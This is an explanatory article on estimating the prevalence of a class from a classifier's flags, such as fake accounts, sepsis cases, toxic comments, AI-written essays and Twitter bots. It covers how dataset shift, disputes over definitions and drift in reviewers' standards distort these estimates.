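The auditor can also treat the new scores as a mix of two known distributions, one for fake accounts and one for genuine ones, and try different proportions until the mix resembles the observed scores. In the example above, 14.4% of the new accounts scored 0.9, 20% scored 0.5 and 65.6% scored 0.1.

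| Assumed prevalence | Predicted share at 0.9 | Predicted share at 0.5 | Predicted share at 0.1 | Hellinger distance from the observed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2% | 20% | 68.8% | 0.035 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 20% | 65.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20% | 59.2% | 0.061 |

The Hellinger distance is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, the auditor takes the square root of each share in both distributions, squares the difference between each corresponding pair of roots, adds up the squares, halves the total and takes the square root. The auditor then chooses the prevalence that gives the smallest distance, which is rarely zero with real data.

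Matching needs enough labelled cases from each class to show how their scores are distributed, but unlike the expectation-maximisation method, it does not need the scores to be accurate probabilities. Scores usually take many values, so the auditor has to group them into bins, and the choice of bins can affect the result.

### How the methods compare

Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, compared the methods on simulated data in which the assumption held exactly.

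| Method | What it needs | Confidence intervals in Tasche's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected count | Recall and false positive rate | The longest |
| Maximum likelihood, which expectation-maximisation computes | Accurate probabilities and the prevalence in the training data | Among the shortest |
| Matching by Hellinger distance | Score distributions for each class | Much shorter than the corrected count's, but they sometimes missed the true value too often |

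The corrected count does badly because it reduces each score to a yes or no. A variant that averages the scores and corrects that average gave intervals about as short as those from maximum likelihood.

Better classifiers also give more precise estimates. Tasche (2021) measures a classifier's quality by how often a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For a sample of 100 cases at 20% prevalence, raising that share from 76% to 96% cuts the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate from about 10 percentage points to 5. Even with a perfect classifier, the standard error would be 4 points, because the number of positives in a sample varies by chance.

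*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) introduced a method called Precise Quantifier. It sorts scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases, then estimates the two score distributions and the prevalence together. Its intervals therefore reflect uncertainty in the labelled data as well as the new data. The equal-count bins also protect it from distorted probabilities. In a test that pushed all scores upwards without changing their order, methods with fixed-width bins became less accurate, but Precise Quantifier did not.

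The team compared Precise Quantifier with 11 other methods on simulated data, product and film reviews, and predictions of whether HIV strains resist antibodies. Precise Quantifier generally gave the narrowest intervals that still contained the true value often enough, provided the classifier was good and the labelled sample was large relative to the new sample. Expectation-maximisation came second on width, and its estimates were often slightly closer to the truth. Its intervals were as narrow as Precise Quantifier's or narrower in two tests with 250 labelled and 1,000 new cases.

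*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) develops prevalence intervals for several classes that are valid even for small samples. The method puts a confidence interval around every entry in the confusion matrix and every observed share, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the lowest and highest prevalence of each class that fits all of these intervals. The range of 3.0% to 3.8% for the network's stated error rates is a simple version of the same idea.

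Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method, which carried the ranges through each step of solving the equations. Their guarantee requires prior probability shift to hold exactly. They also tested their method on street images from Singapore and Boston, where that assumption probably failed, and they present those results without the guarantee.

These comparisons are a limited guide for rare classes. Most of the tests by Igiraneza and colleagues used 101 evenly spaced prevalence levels from 0% to 100%, only two of which were at or below 1%. The lowest prevalence in Tasche's 2019 simulations was 5%. Many of the new samples contained 250 cases, which at 1% prevalence would include only two or three positives. A method can have a small average error across all levels and still be useless for a class as rare as the fake accounts on the network.

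### Why these estimates are not independent

An auditor cannot check a classifier's flag volume against a prevalence estimate that any of these methods derived from the same classifier's output. The corrected count is the prevalence at which the stated error rates would produce the observed flag rate, so the check will always show perfect agreement, even if the stated error rates are false.

Suppose again that the network reports a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In fact, 1% of accounts are fake and the true false positive rate is 3.1%. An update then makes the system flag more genuine accounts, which raises the flag rate from 4% to 6%.

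| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 4% | 6% |
| True prevalence | 1% | 1% |
| Prevalence from the corrected count | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| True precision | 22.5% | 15% |
| Precision calculated from the stated rates | 76% | 84% |

All of the additional flags are wrong, but the calculation counts them as an increase in fake accounts, so the system's estimated precision rises as the system gets worse.

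Using scores does not solve the problem, because expectation-maximisation and score matching will both count more fakes if genuine accounts begin to receive high scores. The operator's labels also follow its own definition of a fake account, so estimates based on them cannot show that the rule is too broad.

An auditor could measure the error rates again by labelling a random sample of the network's accounts without seeing the flags. But that sample would already give an independent estimate of prevalence, which the classifier's output could at most make more precise.

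The methods are more useful with a different classifier. Outside researchers could train their own, measure its errors on accounts they have labelled, and apply it to a random sample from the network. The estimate would then not depend on the audited system's decisions. But the two classifiers could still make the same mistakes, as AI models from different companies often do, so the researchers would need to check by hand some of the accounts that both flag.

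## How these estimates fail when more than prevalence changes

Labelling accounts is expensive, so researchers who build their own classifier will want to measure its error rates once and reuse them on later samples. Reusing them is safe under prior probability shift, which requires the distribution of scores among fake accounts and the distribution among genuine accounts to stay the same.

### Three kinds of change

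Flu comes close to meeting this requirement. More people have it in January than in July, but it causes much the same fever and cough in both months. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) also gives disease prevalence as an example of prior probability shift. The assumption can still fail for flu, because people without flu are more likely to have a cold in January, and a classifier that relies on coughs will wrongly flag more of them.

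In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features is as likely to be positive as before. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, give the example of shoppers judging whether a product review is helpful, based on features such as its length and whether it has pictures. If a shop makes it easier to upload pictures, more of its reviews may be helpful, even though shoppers judge any given review as they did before.

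In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the example of sorting news into local and world stories. A report on a council meeting in Leeds is local news to a reader in Leeds but not to one in Madrid, although the text is identical. On the invented social network, the label's meaning would change if the operator extended its ban on fake accounts to pseudonyms.

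Prior probability shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse because prevalence can change in both. Under prior probability shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, whereas under covariate shift the calibration curve, which gives the share of cases at each score that are truly positive, may stay the same instead.

When prevalence changes, the distribution of scores within each class and the share of positives at each score cannot both stay the same unless the scores separate the classes perfectly. In the earlier example with three scores, the distribution within each class did not change, but the share of fakes among accounts that scored 0.9 dropped from 90% to 50%.

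Wu and Resnick suggest using the direction of causation to judge whether the class distributions or the calibration curve is more likely to be stable. A disease causes its symptoms, which favours stable class distributions. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which favours a stable calibration curve. But the curve can move even if readers' judgments stay the same, because a classifier can give different kinds of comments the same score. Suppose it gives 0.5 both to mild insults, which most readers find toxic, and to swearing among friends, which most do not. If swearing among friends becomes more common, a smaller share of the comments that score 0.5 will be toxic.

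### A false rise in prevalence

Suppose the researchers' classifier starts with the same recall (80%) and false positive rate (3.2%) as the network's system. A year later, 100 of the 10,000 accounts are still fake. But many genuine users now schedule their posts with an app, and the regular timing makes them look like bots, so the classifier's false positive rate doubles.

| | When the researchers measured the error rates | A year later |
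|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 320 | 640 |
| Flag rate | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| True prevalence | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prevalence from the corrected count | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The corrected count still subtracts the old false positive rate, so the 320 extra false flags raise the estimated prevalence of fakes to (7.20 − 3.23)/(80 − 3.23) = 5.2%. Even a one-percentage-point increase in the false positive rate would have added about 1.3 points to the estimate, which is more than the true prevalence. The network's own system would still flag 4% of accounts if the app did not affect it. An auditor who compared that 4% with the 5.2% estimate could not show that any of the network's flags were false, although 80% of them would be.

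Flag rates can also change this quickly in practice. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone does not explain the rise, because the number of alerts per day increased by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

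The team did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been correct, false or a mixture. Correcting the count with fixed error rates would have meant attributing all of them to sepsis. The estimated prevalence would have risen by at least 11 percentage points, because the correction divides the change in the flag rate by r − f, which is never more than 1. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

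### Calibrating on one dataset and extrapolating to another

Wu and Resnick divide prevalence estimation into two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers run a classifier on a base dataset, have people label a sample of it, and estimate the calibration curve. The sample can include extra cases from rare score ranges, since the curve depends only on the share of positives at each score. The researchers then combine the curve with the scores of the whole base dataset to estimate how many cases of each class received each score.

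In the extrapolation phase, researchers run the same classifier on a new dataset without labelling any of it. They then have to assume that either the calibration curve or the class distributions are the same as in the base dataset.

The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. The base dataset here is the 1,000 accounts from the three-score example. In it, 50% of the accounts that scored 0.9 are fake, as are 10% of those that scored 0.5 and 1.2% of those that scored 0.1. The table shows what each assumption implies for four sets of new scores.

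| New accounts scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | Estimate with a stable calibration curve | Estimate with stable class distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4%, 20%, 65.6% (same as the base) | 10% | 10% |
| 27.2%, 20%, 52.8% | 16% | 30% |
| 5%, 20%, 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 42% | 100% |

The researchers get the 16% in the second row by multiplying each group's size by its old share of fakes and adding the results: 0.272 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.528 × 1.2%. If prevalence had risen to 30% with stable class distributions, this method would have shown less than a third of the increase. Its estimates always fall between 1.2% and 50%, the lowest and highest points on the curve.

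Assuming stable class distributions has the opposite effect. If the calibration curve was actually stable and prevalence rose only to 16%, the estimate would still be 30%. In the last two rows, the estimate hits the limits of 0% and 100% because no mix of the old distributions could have so few or so many accounts scoring 0.9.

Wu and Resnick also simulated base and target datasets of 20,000 items each, with a strong classifier and a weak one.

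| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence, base to target | Target estimate, stable curve assumed | Target estimate, stable classes assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class distributions | Strong | 20% to 60% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class distributions | Weak | 20% to 60% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% to 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% to 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

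Under the correct assumption, every estimate was within two percentage points of the true value, even with the weak classifier. Under the wrong one, estimates from the strong classifier were off by 3 to 7 points, while those from the weak classifier missed most of a 40-point rise in one case and showed a 67-point rise in the other, when the true rise was 2 points. An auditor who is unsure which assumption holds therefore has good reason to use the most accurate classifier available.

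### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from the Google-owned company Jigsaw. For calibration, they selected about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make readers want to leave the discussion, and the majority decided the label.

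For each news story, they took the same number of comments from each of the three platforms, so that a controversial story could not count for more on one platform than on another. Their main estimates of the share of comments that were toxic were 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit.

For late 2022, the method that assumed a stable calibration curve estimated that Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit, while the method that assumed stable class distributions estimated that it was less toxic. The gap between the two methods was much larger than the sampling error, so a confidence interval that covered only sampling error would have been misleadingly narrow.

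In May 2022, Perspective API changed and suddenly gave many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick recalibrated the new version on the same labelled comments from 2021. Estimates that assumed stable class distributions still dropped sharply at the change, while those that assumed a stable calibration curve rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. Actual toxicity was unlikely to have changed abruptly and permanently that week, so Wu and Resnick consider the stable curve the better assumption for this task. They did not label any comments from 2022, so they could not check the estimates directly.

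The curves also differed between platforms. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two, so an auditor should not use one platform's curve for another. On all three, fewer than half of the comments with that score were toxic. Averaging the raw scores gave estimates that were far too high all year.

### Experiments with product reviews

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six estimation methods under several kinds of shift, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In most tests, a review counted as positive if it gave more than three stars. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews at a time, estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500, and compared each estimate with the share calculated from the star ratings.

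The table gives the average error in percentage points. In the first test, only prevalence changed, rising or falling by 50 points. In the other two tests, the team trained the classifier on electronics reviews and applied it to book reviews.

| Method | Prevalence changes by 50 points | Electronics to books, prevalence stays at 50% | Electronics to books, prevalence rises from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
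| Counting flags | 17 | 11 | 23 |
| Corrected count | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Averaging the scores | 16 | 7 | 21 |
| Corrected average of the scores | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Score matching | 3 | 14 | 19 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 3 | 20 | 24 |

Expectation-maximisation was among the best methods when only prevalence changed and the worst when only the product changed. In the second test, reusing the old prevalence of 50% without consulting the classifier would have produced no error. In the third, it would have been off by 25 percentage points, and even the best method was only slightly more accurate.

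Expectation-maximisation can still be worth using when the product mix changes moderately, rather than completely, along with prevalence. When the share of book reviews changed by 50 points and prevalence rose from 50% to 75%, its estimate was off by 2 to 3 points, compared with 11 for averaging the scores.

In another test, the team changed prevalence by adding or removing positive reviews of only one of the two products. Such shifts are common, because a broad class often grows when one hidden subgroup does. Researchers who monitor plankton, for example, combine many species into larger groups. The corrected methods became less accurate because the typical positive review had changed. Counting flags and averaging scores became more accurate, but only because two errors partly cancelled out.

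The invented network would have this problem if one type of fake account became more common. Suppose half of its 100 fakes are crude and half are sophisticated, and the system catches 95% of the crude ones and 65% of the others, for an overall recall of 80%. If 400 crude fakes replace genuine accounts, recall rises to 92%. The correction still uses 80%, so it gives a prevalence of 5.8% when the true figure is 5%. This error is much smaller than the one from doubling the false positive rate.

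Finally, the team changed the definition of a positive review between training and testing by using different star-rating cut-offs. Each of the five ratings made up an equal share of the data. If everything above one star was positive in training but only five stars counted in testing, prevalence fell from 80% to 20% without any change in the reviews. A classifier that had learned the old definition perfectly would still flag 80% of the reviews. All six methods did worse as the definitions moved further apart, and González and colleagues know of no quantification method designed for this problem.

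Medical definitions can differ in a similar way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated one model in a single US health system and found that the model's precision and its ability to separate patients with and without sepsis varied substantially with the definition.

Most of these experiments with reviews used prevalences between 25% and 75%, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how the methods would perform on a class as rare as the network's fakes.

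### When accuracy varies with prevalence

The corrected count treats prevalence and error rates as separate, but the same circumstances can affect both. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

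*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the nine hospitals with two other studies. On average, a random patient with sepsis scored higher than a random patient without it 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that almost all of the variation in the results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance.

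At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's newer model also had very different false positive rates across the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% |

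The two systems with the most sepsis, Oregon and Michigan, also had the highest false positive rates, but Michigan had more false alerts than Oregon despite having less sepsis. Both are specialist centres with complex patients. Each of the four sites had also fine-tuned the model on its own records, and four sites are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of other differences.

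An auditor who transferred error rates between these sites would get absurd results, as with Michigan and Houston. Applying MetroHealth's 4% false positive rate and the same 60% recall to Michigan's flag rate of about 19% would give a corrected sepsis rate of about 26%, more than six times the true rate.

If hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have higher false alert rates, correcting every hospital's count with the average error rates will exaggerate the differences in prevalence between hospitals. The correction will count the extra false alerts at high-sepsis hospitals as cases, and will subtract too many alerts at hospitals with little sepsis. An auditor would then overestimate prevalence at the hospitals with the most false alerts, where checking for overreach matters most.

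### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can begin by checking whether any mix of the two classes' old score distributions reproduces the new scores. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) turns this into a formal test. The auditor finds the closest mix and measures the remaining gap, for example with the Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the assumption of prior probability shift is false.

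In the three-score example, 20% of both fake and genuine accounts scored 0.5, so any mix of the two has 20% of accounts at that score. If 35% of a large new sample scored 0.5, no prevalence could explain it. The test has little power if the auditor has only yes-or-no flags, because any flag rate between the false positive rate and the recall fits some prevalence.

The test can pass even when the assumption is false. Suppose 10% of accounts are still fake, but genuine accounts now look riskier. The share of genuine accounts scoring 0.9 has doubled from 8% to 16%, and the share scoring 0.1 has dropped from 72% to 64%. Overall, 21.6% of accounts score 0.9, 20% score 0.5 and 58.4% score 0.1. A mix of the old distributions with 21.25% fakes reproduces these numbers exactly, so the test passes even though the estimate is more than twice the true prevalence.

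As another check, Wu and Resnick suggest calibrating two classifiers on the same labelled data and using each to estimate the new prevalence under each assumption. If the classifiers' estimates agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible. The check is weaker if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

The most informative test is to label some of the new data, and a small sample is sometimes enough. When the scheduling app doubled the false positive rate, the corrected count put prevalence at 5.2%, which implies that 57% of the classifier's 720 flags were correct, but only 11% were. If reviewers labelled 100 of those flagged accounts at random, they would find about 11 fakes instead of 57, a difference too large to be due to chance. The auditor should again mix in unflagged accounts so that reviewers don't know which ones were flagged. A sample this small would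 give only a rough estimate of recall, because only 20 of the 9,280 unflagged accounts are fake.

With a larger sample that covers the whole range of scores, the auditor can re-estimate both the calibration curve and the class distributions and see which changed. For other datasets collected in a similar way, Wu and Resnick propose using whichever stayed stable.

Fresh labels are also the only one of these checks that can reveal a change in what the label means. If the network extends its rule to pseudonyms but doesn't change its classifier, every account keeps its old score, so the mix test and the comparison of two classifiers will give the same results as before. Fresh labels will reveal the change only if reviewers apply the new rule.

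## When the prevalence figure is disputed

Fresh labels can show how many accounts break a given rule, but the auditor and the operator may not agree on the rule. The auditor should work out what they disagree about before paying for more labels.

### Measurement, definition and authority

In a measurement dispute, both sides mean the same thing by "fake account" but have different estimates of how many there are. One team might find 5 accounts with no real person behind them in a random sample of 500, and another might find 12. A larger sample, or a check of each team's labelling errors, would bring the two estimates together.

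In a definition dispute, the two sides could agree on the facts about every account and still report different figures. On the invented social network, for example, prevalence is 1% without the pseudonymous accounts and 4.75% with them. More data cannot narrow the gap because both figures already come from a count of every account.

In an authority dispute, the two sides understand each other's definitions but disagree about whose should apply. The network may argue that its terms of service should determine which accounts it can remove, while its users argue that the law should. Evidence about the harm that pseudonymous accounts cause might persuade some people, but only a court, a legislature or an agreement between the parties can settle the question.

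A simple way to tell these apart is to ask each side what figure it would expect under the other's definition. If their answers match, further counting would waste money.

### AI use in student writing

Universities in many countries use software from the American company Turnitin to check student work. For each submission, the software estimates what percentage of the text a language model probably wrote. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 9.8% of 2.1 million UK higher education submissions scored above 80%, according to Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026).

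Surveys of students give a much higher figure for AI use. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The poll was conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank.

The 94% includes students who only asked a chatbot to explain a concept or summarise an article, which need not leave any AI-written text in the essay. 61% had asked for an explanation and 49% for a summary. Dividing 9.8% by 94% therefore does not show that Turnitin catches at most about a tenth of essays containing AI-written text.

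The survey also covered narrower uses. It reports the share of students who had ever done each one, whereas Turnitin counts submissions. To compare the two, the table assumes for illustration that these students did so in a quarter of their work.

| What counts as AI use | Students who had done it | Share of submissions affected | What a 9.8% flag rate would then imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use for assessed work | 94% | 23.5% | At least 58% of cases missed |
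| Enhancing or editing writing with AI | 37% | 9.3% | At least 6% of flags false |
| Generating text, then editing it | 25% | 6.3% | At least 36% of flags false |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 4.3% | At least 57% of flags false |
| Including generated text directly | 12% | 3.0% | At least 69% of flags false |
| Submitting work that AI mostly wrote | Not asked | Unknown | Unknown |

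The same flag rate looks like serious under-detection in the first row and serious over-flagging in the fifth. The result also depends on the assumption that students who used AI did so in a quarter of their submissions. If the students who included generated text directly had done so in at least 82% of their submissions, every flag could be correct under that definition too. The 37% figure is less comparable than the others because it comes from a question about AI use for any purpose, including jobs and hobbies.

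The survey has no figure for the last row, which corresponds most closely to the 80% threshold. Researchers could ask students about this in a new survey, although some would hide it. Even with that figure, a score above 80% might not mean that AI wrote 80% of the essay. Times Higher Education (2026) reported that a researcher, Lucky Atamhenwan, ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin and found that it consistently got the percentage wrong for those partly written by AI.

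Small differences in wording can also change a survey figure greatly. Freeman's (2025) summary of the previous year's survey reported that 18% of students had included AI-generated text directly in their work. Stephenson and Armstrong give 8% for that year, and 18% for text that students had edited with a digital tool.

The flag rate also depends on the definition. About half of US higher education submissions contained at least some AI writing by Turnitin's measure, but only 19.4% scored above 80%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). An outsider who compared the "at least some" rate with an estimate of how many essays were mostly written by AI would find far more flags than the estimate predicts, even if the software made no mistakes.

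The definition of AI use can matter more than the quality of the detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is 16% if 1% of the essays are AI-generated and 95% if half are. Two people who define AI use differently could easily arrive at those two prevalence figures for the same essays.

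### Who decides what students may do

Turnitin does not claim the authority to define misconduct. Its guide *How should I review the AI Writing report?* tells teachers to weigh the score against their knowledge of the student and their institution's policy. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* warns that detection tools do not estimate whether a student broke the rules.

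Those rules vary. In the UK survey, 37% of students agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI and 36% disagreed. Stephenson and Armstrong expect that many courses now encourage or require AI in assessed work. The same essay could therefore be misconduct in one course and what the teacher asked for in another.

Students also disagree about which uses are acceptable. 58% considered it acceptable to have AI explain concepts for assessed work, although 61% had done it. 15% considered it acceptable to include generated text directly, and 12% had done it.

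An outsider therefore can't audit Turnitin's 9.8% against a single national prevalence of AI misconduct. An auditor would have to compare flags with breaches of each course's own rules, and a university is much better placed to do that than Turnitin or a newspaper.

### Flags on recent research abstracts

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with published research. They tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

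The team declined to call these flags false positives because some authors may have used AI without disclosing it. The dispute is partly about measurement, because complete records of how the authors wrote their abstracts would show which ones had help from AI.

But even with records, people could disagree about how much help makes an abstract AI-written. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, as an author might before submitting a paper. Pangram flagged 80% of the rewritten recent abstracts and GPTZero flagged 49%. Those percentages are recall if a polished abstract counts as AI writing, but false positive rates if it still counts as the author's own.

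The corrected count depends heavily on this choice. Suppose that neither detector ever flags unassisted text, since neither flagged any of the study's abstracts from before language models, and that all undisclosed AI help was polishing of this kind. Dividing each detector's flag rate by the share of polished text it catches then gives the share of recent abstracts polished with AI, which is 14.9/80.1 = 18.6% for Pangram and 8.9/48.5 = 18.4% for GPTZero. This close agreement makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the two detectors' scores are strongly correlated and they may make the same mistakes.

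If people drafted all the recent abstracts that the detectors flagged and then edited them with AI, the detectors' precision on recent abstracts is 100% for a journal that bans AI editing and 0% for one that bans only AI-generated drafts.

Flag rates also varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detectors may be reacting to their style, since texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher.

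### Automated accounts on Twitter

The share of automated accounts, or bots, on Twitter (now X) became financially important in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company and then argued that its figures were misleading. Twitter had long said that fewer than 5% of its accounts were false or spam. Outside researchers usually estimated the share of bots to be two to four times as high.

In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said that its staff reviewed thousands of randomly chosen accounts every quarter. Several trained reviewers separately judged whether each account broke the company's rules on spam and platform manipulation. They could see private information, such as how the account was registered.

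This is close to the random sampling an auditor would want, but the result covers only "monetisable daily active users", Twitter's term for accounts that log in on a given day and can be shown advertising. Twitter also stopped counting accounts once it identified them as spam. The 5% is therefore an estimate of the spam that remained after enforcement, and comparing it with the number of suspensions would be misleading. Twitter reported 237.8 million such users in mid-2022, so it estimated that at most 11.9 million of them were false or spam accounts. Its chief executive said it suspended more than half a million accounts a day. At that rate, suspensions would exceed 11.9 million within 24 days, even if every suspension was correct.

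The best-known outside estimate comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017). The researchers trained a classifier, Botometer, on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, and applied it to 14 million active English-language accounts. They estimated that 9% to 15% were bots, depending on the training data and the threshold. They acknowledged that the estimate also depended heavily on the definition of a bot.

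*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a review of the research, reports that the team measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11% for the classifier on one of its test sets. At those rates, the classifier would flag at least 15% of accounts even if none were bots. Its error rates on ordinary accounts may have been lower, but no one could confirm that from the 9% to 15% figure.

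Twitter rejected the outside estimate. In *Questions for the Record* (2018), its answers to a US Senate committee, it argued that researchers overestimate the number of bots because they cannot see email addresses, phone numbers or login histories. It added that they count malicious accounts that its filters have already dealt with. Both objections are about measurement, and independent researchers with access to the private data could have tested them.

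More public data did little to resolve the dispute. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, applied a simpler version of Botometer to accounts in an archive of tweets from mid-2021. About 11% of the accounts had since disappeared, and his estimate of bot prevalence depended on how he treated them.

| Treatment of accounts that had disappeared | Estimated share of bots |
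|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8.6% |
| Score every account on its profile at the time of the tweet | 16.5% |
| Count all of them as bots | About 20% |

*Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) collected every tweet from a 24-hour period. Nearly 20% of the 40 million accounts active that day had a bot score above 0.5. With so many accounts there was almost no sampling error, but the researchers still described the variety of definitions of a bot as a major obstacle to estimating prevalence.

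A bot can be a fake supporter of a politician or a service that sends earthquake warnings. Yang and Menczer (2022), in *How many bots are on Twitter?*, note that some bots are useful and that it was unclear which accounts Musk meant. Many accounts are also partly automated, for example because their owners schedule posts. An earlier study, cited in *Tweets as impact indicators* (2014), classed 10.5% of accounts as bots and another 36.2% as "cyborgs" that combine human and automated activity. Counting cyborgs as bots would raise prevalence to 46.7%.

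Musk completed the purchase in October 2022. He then controlled Twitter's definition of spam, but there was still no figure that everyone accepted.

### The case against the outside tools

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argue that researchers cannot measure prevalence by counting the accounts that Botometer flags. A lower threshold flags more accounts, so researchers can choose one that gives the prevalence they expect. The best threshold also depends on how common bots are, so choosing one already assumes a prevalence.

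Botometer's basic score assumes that about half of accounts are bots. A second score, meant to be a true probability, assumes 15%. An account needs 85% on the first scale to reach 50% on the second, by the formula for adjusting scores to a new prevalence. The 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer, so any estimate based on the second score partly repeats the tool's own earlier result.

Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study of accounts that followed German political parties on Twitter. The original study had found that 9.9% of followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, or 270,572 of 521,991 accounts. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th one and examined these 109 accounts by hand. None was a "social bot", which they defined as an automated account that poses as a human to manipulate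 opinion.

If their judgments were right and the 109 accounts were representative, at most about 2.8% of the flagged accounts were social bots under this definition. That is about 7,400 accounts, or 1.4% of all the followers they studied, not counting any bots that Botometer missed.

The definition is narrow and excludes harmless news bots. But Gallwitz and Kreil found that most of the flagged accounts showed no sign of automation, so a wider definition would make only a few more of the flags correct. Their disagreement with Botometer's users is therefore mostly about measurement. Other researchers can check it because they published their list of accounts.

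### When reviewers' standards drift

Human labels may not settle the dispute, because reviewers can change how they apply a definition without noticing, even when they use one written definition for every case.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots throughout came from the blue end of the range. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The students who saw a steady mix did not change their standard.

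Six further experiments tested how general the effect was.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Students knew that blue dots would become rarer | They still widened the category |
| Some students had instructions to stay consistent, and some of these could also win $10 for it | They still widened it |
| Blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually | They still widened it |
| Blue dots became more common instead of rarer | They narrowed it |
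| Students judged whether faces were threatening | They called more neutral faces threatening as threatening ones became rare |
| Students judged whether research proposals were ethical | They rejected more ambiguous proposals as unethical ones became rare |

These were small groups, mostly of Harvard students, and professional reviewers may behave differently. Other research has often found the opposite. In many searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours on scans, people become more reluctant to report targets and miss more of them.

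Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) suggest in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that feedback helps explain the difference. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells, and lowered the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. When participants were told after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly. The widening that Levari and colleagues found seems most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know the prevalence and have no clear standard to apply.

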